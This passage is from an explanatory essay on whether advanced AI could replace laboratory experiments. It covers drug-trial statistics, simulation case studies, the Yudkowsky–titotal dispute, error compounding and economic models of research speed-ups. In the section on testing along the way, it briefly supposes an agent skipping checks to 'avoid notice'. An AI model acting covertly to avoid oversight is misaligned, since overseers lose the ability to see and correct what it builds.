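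One AI agent noticed that a reverse transcriptase gene in a virus that infects bacteria was next to an unfamiliar gene and a row of repeated pieces of DNA. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the repeats are highly active during infection. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Human scientists did all the laboratory experiments.

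Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had already found the enzyme in 2022, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude scopre un enzima simile a CRISPR*. He also says his team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic disputes his claims. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a Stanford team independently described a comparable but distinct system.

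If the Copenhagen research influenced Claude, the discovery is weaker evidence of what an AI system can find in raw data by itself. Yoon and colleagues cite transcripts in which Claude examines the DNA and recognises the unusual repeats. These show how Claude found the pattern during that session, but they can't show everything that shaped the model beforehand.

Most of the work remains, whoever deserves the credit. Bonnie Berger, a computational biologist at MIT, said in TecnoAndroid that scientists find interesting patterns fairly often, and that the hard part is working out their function through analysis and experiments. That work took about 20 years for CRISPR.

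### What happens in patients

New drugs usually go through three phases of testing in people. The first mainly checks safety and dose, the second looks for signs that the drug helps patients, and the third tests that benefit in larger groups. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the AI-discovered drugs that had finished each of the first two phases by the end of 2023. The last column shows the range of success rates consistent with these small samples.

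| Phase | Drugs that finished | Successes | Success rate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 21 | 88% | 68–97% |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12–74% |

The phase 1 rate was well above the industry's usual rate, while the phase 2 rate was about normal. The count also included old drugs that AI had matched to new diseases.

A gap between the phases would make sense. Chemists can often predict whether a molecule will dissolve, reach the blood or stick to the wrong protein. But Phase 2 also tests whether blocking the chosen protein helps against the disease, which is much harder to predict.

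Individual results since then have been mixed. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a phase 2 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring it had developed using AI. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. But the trial had only 71 patients in four groups, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The same year, Recursion dropped a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels because early signs of benefit did not last.

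The best result so far for physical simulation may be zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug whose designers used calculations of binding strength to choose which molecules to make. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, reported that the drug had met its main goals in two phase 3 trials. Takeda still needed every phase of clinical testing to learn whether the drug was safe and effective.

### The cases compared

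Simulation has replaced the most experiments where engineers could validate it on systems very similar to the new one. Knowing the physical laws was not enough for simulation to replace experiments on fusion or chips.

| Case | Are the laws known? | Can they be computed? | Are there measurements to validate against? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear stockpile | Mostly | With approximations | More than 1,000 past tests | No explosive tests since 1992 |
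| Car crashes and aircraft wings | Yes | Often to within a few percent | Tests of similar designs | Far fewer physical tests |
| NIF in 2012 | Mostly | With large errors | None close to ignition | Codes predicted ignition ten years too early |
| NIF in 2022 | Mostly | After correction from past shots | Repeat shots of a similar design | A useful probability of ignition |
| Computer chips | Yes | For some states, never for all | Each fabricated version | Most projects need another version |
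| Self-driving cars | Not for human behaviour | Roughly | Millions of miles on roads | Simulation supplements driving |
| Protein binders | Yes | With learned approximations | Many known protein structures | Tens of tests instead of thousands |
| New materials | Yes | Roughly, and usually without disorder | Many known crystals | Long lists, few confirmed and useful |
| New drugs | For chemistry, often not for disease | For some properties of the molecule | Trials of earlier drugs | Fewer molecules to make, but no phase skipped |

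## Whether reasoning could make experiments unnecessary

Engineers and scientists needed measurements in all of those cases. A superintelligence would reason much better than they did, so it might learn more from the same measurements, perhaps enough to skip the next experiment.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and people like Einstein are a thousand times as common. Someone outside this world sends it pictures by making stars flicker, at one bit per second, with ten years between pictures. Scientists conclude from the first two pictures that they show moving objects in five-dimensional space. The third shows them how the objects accelerate.

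Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information available to him. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity by the third frame as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though it might still consider Newton's mechanics more likely.

Three frames are the fewest that can show acceleration, because two positions give only a speed. At 30 frames per second, the apple falls further between the second and third frames than between the first and second by

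9.8 × (1/30)² ≈ 0.011 metres,

or 1.1 centimetres. If the camera locates the apple to within a millimetre each time, the three frames give its acceleration to within about 20 percent.

### What a bit can rule out

A message of n bits can take 2ⁿ forms, so it can sort rival hypotheses into at most 2ⁿ groups. If the groups are equally likely, the message leaves one group, which held 1/2ⁿ of the original probability. An unequal split can eliminate more by luck, but it eliminates less on average. Each extra bit therefore eliminates, on average, at most half of the remaining probability.

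This bound is not very restrictive. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one hypothesis in a million. A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, has about 7.4 million bits, so three frames have about 22 million. Most of those bits are redundant, but even one percent of them would be 220,000. The equations of general relativity would probably fit into a few thousand bits.

The number of bits matters less than whether they are relevant to the question. As with the chat messages and the employee's password, evidence that is equally likely under every hypothesis doesn't change the odds between them. If relativity and Newton's theory predict the same frames, even 22 million bits won't change the odds. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

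### What the camera can't see

For slow objects near the Earth, the two theories differ by a fraction of about

GM / rc² ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Over a fall of one metre, that comes to less than a nanometre. A camera with 1,000 pixels along the same metre resolves about a millimetre, so it falls short by a factor of roughly a million.

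Averaging many measurements reduces random errors, but only by the square root of their number. A millionfold improvement would take 10¹² frames, or about a thousand years of video. Lens distortion and air resistance would not average out. The observer also has to learn the strength of gravity from the same video, so a tiny uniform change would look like a slightly heavier planet.

titotal argues that a webcam would not even establish Newton's law of gravity, by which all masses attract one another. Two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, this would move each apple by about 1.3 nanometres if nothing else acted on it. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, because of a slip in dividing by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured this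 kind of attraction in the 1790s, but he needed 160-kilogram balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

Several simpler explanations also fit the video. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. titotal illustrated the essay with an apple and some blades of grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made by software that contained neither theory of gravity.

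Defenders reply that titotal attacks a stronger claim than the one in the story. The story claims only that the mind would consider the theory, which is much easier than finding it probable. A mind that knew the mathematics of curved space as well as people know ordinary geometry might find Einstein's equation short and natural. The frames also show colours, shadows and reflections in addition to the apple's path, and the existence of a camera is evidence about the physics of the world.

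titotal's spaceship also gives the defenders some help. Einstein reached general relativity partly by noticing that a person in a closed room can't tell gravity from steady acceleration. But he already had special relativity, which grew out of the theory of light and electricity, and physicists had built that theory on decades of experiments. Three colour values per pixel are a poor substitute for those.

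Yudkowsky's exact claim may therefore be true, but it supports much less than it seems to. A machine can list theories without observing anything, but it has to know which one is right before it can build something that depends on it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei notes that today's particle physicists have many theories but lack the data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

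### A device that works the first time

An AI system with internet access can skip the apple and look up general relativity. It would be more useful to know whether such a system could design something complicated, such as a medicine or a microscopic machine, that worked the first time anyone built it. The argument that it could has four premises:

- Physicists already know the relevant laws.
- A computer can work out their consequences accurately enough.
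- Existing records contain the other facts that the designer needs.
- The remaining errors don't add up to failure.

Physicists know the laws of everyday matter, but drug developers often don't know the higher-level rules of a disease. An agent can avoid such gaps if it can choose what to build, but not if it wants to cure a particular disease.

The calculations are less reliable, since even the best band-gap methods are typically off by 0.3 electronvolts. Defenders answer that a designer doesn't have to predict the properties of every material. It needs to find just one design, among a huge number of possible ones, that uses only materials and shapes for which the calculations are reliable. This is a strong reply, because human engineers work the same way. But engineers know where their calculations are reliable mainly from comparing them with measurements, so the designer can move only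 a limited distance from what people have already tested.

The existing records probably contain many undiscovered facts. Amodei points out that biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. A better reasoner might have realised this much earlier. It would still have relied on experiments that biologists had done for other reasons, and someone would still have had to test whether the editing worked in human cells.

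Other facts are missing altogether. Amodei once measured proteins in bulk, and he recalls that such data often don't show which type of cell, or which part of the cell, a protein came from. Biologists rarely have data that isolate one effect from the thousands of other things going on in a cell. Even the people in Yudkowsky's story don't rely on reasoning alone. Once they reach the aliens' internet, they read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments in them than the aliens did.

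### How errors add up

If a plan has 20 independent steps and each works with a probability of 90 percent, the whole plan works with a probability of

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

For a 20-step plan to have a 95 percent chance of success, each step would need a success rate of about 99.7 percent, assuming the steps fail independently. If all 20 depend on the same approximation, they tend to succeed or fail together. In that case, if each step has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance for the whole plan could be as high as 90 percent.

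A designer can also add backup parts. If each step fails only when every copy of a part fails, the odds improve quickly:

| Design | Each step works | All 20 steps work |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of each part | 90% | 12% |
| Two independent copies | 99% | 82% |
| Three independent copies | 99.9% | 98% |
| Any number of copies, with a 2% chance per step of an error they share | At most 98% | At most 67% |

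The last row matters most for an agent that has only simulated its design. Extra copies protect against manufacturing flaws, which differ from one copy to the next, but not against a mistake in the simulation, which affects every copy. The designer would need backups that work in different ways, so that one wrong calculation couldn't disable all of them.

Safety margins help even more where a part only has to be strong enough. Suppose the errors in calculated strength follow a bell curve with a typical size of 10 percent. A part designed to just hold its load will break half the time. With 20 percent extra strength it breaks about 5 percent of the time, and with 50 percent extra only about once in 2,300 cases. Twenty parts with 50 percent extra strength would all hold 99 percent of the time. Because of this kind of margin, the A380's wing would have survived the largest load expected in service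 even though it failed its test.

Many parts can't be made safer by exceeding their target. A drug that binds too weakly does nothing, but one that binds too strongly may stick to other proteins or stay in the body too long. A molecular part that has to fit into another can be too large or too small. Designers of such parts can only predict more accurately or use components with a known record. If twenty components each fail once in a thousand uses, all twenty will work 98 percent of the time, but people learn such failure rates from testing.

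Testing along the way also saves work. In the 20-step plan, a builder who checks each step and redoes the failures performs about 22 steps on average, counting repeats. One who runs all 20 steps before checking any needs about 165 steps on average, or just over eight complete runs. An agent might skip the checks to save time or avoid notice, but it would then need a far more reliable design.

### The dispute over molecular machines

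Molecular nanotechnology is the usual example of a technology that a superintelligence might design without a laboratory. In the 1980s the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines the size of large molecules that would build products by guiding other molecules into exact positions. In *That Alien Message*, the humans first solve the aliens' equivalent of the protein folding problem and do some engineering in simulation. They then build simple molecular machines, which build better ones. All of this takes three days of the aliens' time, in which the humans have half a billion years to think.

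The chemist Richard Smalley objected that a machine's "fingers" would be too thick to handle single atoms and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his machines would guide reactive molecules without such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines. Ribosomes, which assemble proteins one amino acid at a time, prove that some molecular machines are possible, but evolution produced them through billions of years of trial and error. They also work in water and make only certain kinds of molecule, so they don't show that Drexler's more general machines would work.

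Drexler's designs use stiff, diamond-like parts, which should be easier to simulate than floppy proteins. But nobody has the tools to make such parts. The first machines would probably have to be made of proteins, DNA or other molecules that laboratories can already produce, and their behavior is much harder to predict. So the agent would face its greatest uncertainty at the start, before it had any machines of its own to help.

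Protein design gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to skip experiments. About 46 percent of BindCraft's designs stuck to their targets. If a machine needed 20 new parts and each had that chance of working, an untested design would have about a 1 in 5.6 million chance of getting all 20 right. If a laboratory tested ten candidates for each part, or 200 in total, it would have a 96 percent chance of finding a working version of all 20. The parts would still have to work together, and moving parts are harder to design than ones that only need to stick.

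A superintelligence would surely design better proteins than BindCraft. If each part had a 99 percent chance of working, an untested set of 20 would work 82 percent of the time. Nobody knows whether existing data and feasible calculations are enough to reach that accuracy for a machine unlike any in nature.

Some defenders add that an agent without a laboratory could still get feedback. Its design could include many variants and a way for the successful ones to carry on, or its first machine could take the measurements needed to design the next. This makes success more plausible, but the agent would then be running experiments inside its own product.

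### Fewer and better experiments

Many people who expect AI to transform science think researchers will still need experiments, but will need fewer and run them faster. The information bound shows how large the reduction could be. Suppose exactly one of a cell's 20,000 genes makes it vulnerable to a poison, and switching that gene off protects it. Finding the gene by testing one at a time would take about 10,000 experiments on average.

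A cleverer researcher gives every gene a 15-digit binary number. In the first experiment she switches off all the genes whose first digit is 1, in the second all those whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the cells survive the first experiment, the gene she is looking for has 1 as its first digit, and if they die, it has 0. She needs fifteen experiments to find the whole number, and she can run them all at once.

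The search would be harder in real cells, because switching off half of a cell's genes kills it, and several genes may contribute to the effect. If each result also had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, it would provide only about half a bit of information, and she would need at least 27 experiments. Still, a good plan can replace many experiments when the possible answers have a structure it can use.

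Better candidates also need smaller trials. The number of patients required to detect a drug's benefit is proportional to

(natural variation between patients / size of the benefit)²,

so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work. A strong effect doesn't shorten the wait for a slow disease, though. He notes that research on ageing would need reliable early signs of whether a treatment works, since the process itself takes decades.

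Amodei suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task gains from additional intelligence. An air force with too few planes gains nothing from more pilots, and a very intelligent agent can likewise be limited by something other than intelligence. He lists possible limits, including the speed of the physical world, missing data, unpredictable systems, human rules and the laws of physics. He expects an AI system to get around some of these over time, for example by inventing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment.

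The number of experiments that must be done in sequence matters most. A project might have 20 rounds, each with two months of thinking and one month in the laboratory.

| Change | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 months | – |
| Thinking takes no time | 20 months | 3 times |
| Better planning also cuts the rounds to five | 5 months | 12 times |
| Each experiment also takes half as long | 2.5 months | 24 times |

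Once thinking takes no time, an AI can speed up research further only by making the rounds of experiments fewer or shorter. Amodei believes that a minimum number of rounds is unavoidable, because researchers learn things from experiments that they couldn't have deduced. He guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but he is very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years in one year.

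Amodei bases his tenfold figure on the history of biology's most important tools, such as CRISPR and genome sequencing. He estimates that biologists make about one such discovery a year, and that together these account for more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than a long random search. Most also don't depend on one another, so many teams could work on them at once. These are reasonable arguments that talent is scarce, but the tenfold figure is still a guess, and Amodei runs a company that sells AI.

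### How much experiments would slow research

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar forecast for technology as a whole. It estimates that making a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort. It rounds this up to 1,000 and multiplies by ten to allow for experiments and equipment, which gives a 10,000-fold increase. Even in its conservative scenario, the research effort of AI systems grows ten-million-fold in the decade after they match human researchers, so it considers progress this fast more likely than not.

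The paper argues that abundant thinking would make each experiment far more productive. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on planning them and analysing the results. Robots could run more experiments, and simulations could replace some. Fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, could also advance enough to raise average progress across fields.

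But the factor of ten is an assumption. It also treats thinking as a substitute for experiments, so that enough of one can always make up for too little of the other. The economist Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, where the slowest tasks hold back the rest. In his central example, progress depends on the harmonic mean of the tasks, an average that small values dominate. If AI makes some tasks free and instant, the model gives a maximum speed-up of

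1 / s²,

where s is the share of the original budget that went to the tasks AI can't do. One factor of 1/s arises because the whole budget can now go to those tasks, and the other because the finished tasks no longer hold back the average.

Researchers' pay makes up about two-thirds of research spending. Jones calculates that if machines became infinitely productive at their current tasks and also took over a quarter of the tasks people do, research would speed up at most fourfold. If they took over 90 percent of people's tasks, it would speed up at most 225-fold. The real gains would be smaller, because these figures also treat microscopes and other laboratory equipment as infinitely productive.

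The same formula applies if the remaining work is experiments. Unlimited intelligence would speed up progress at most fourfold in a field that spends half its budget on experiments, and at most a hundredfold in a field that spends a tenth. In Jones's own field, economics, a computer can solve in a minute a large statistical problem that would take him a lifetime by hand, but the field has not advanced at anything like that rate.

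His estimate of how strongly slow tasks hold back the others comes from a study of how researchers combine in teams, and it may not apply to machines. The model also measures progress per dollar, so it doesn't capture time spent waiting for experiments that money can't speed up.

Forethought's argument about better planning fits into Jones's model if AI makes experiments more productive. If each dollar spent on experiments yields k times as much, the maximum speed-up becomes k / s². With half the budget going to experiments (s = 0.5), a tenfold gain in productivity would raise the maximum from fourfold to fortyfold. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a better reasoner can learn from each experiment.

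So far that gain has varied widely between tasks. In protein binder design, each success in 2025 took at most about a fiftieth as many tests as in 2022. In phase 2 drug trials, the small sample of AI-discovered drugs did about as well as other drugs, which corresponds to a k of about one. Jones also doubts that fast fields can make up for slow ones. To live much longer, for example, people would need progress against cancer, heart disease and dementia together, because any one of them can be fatal.
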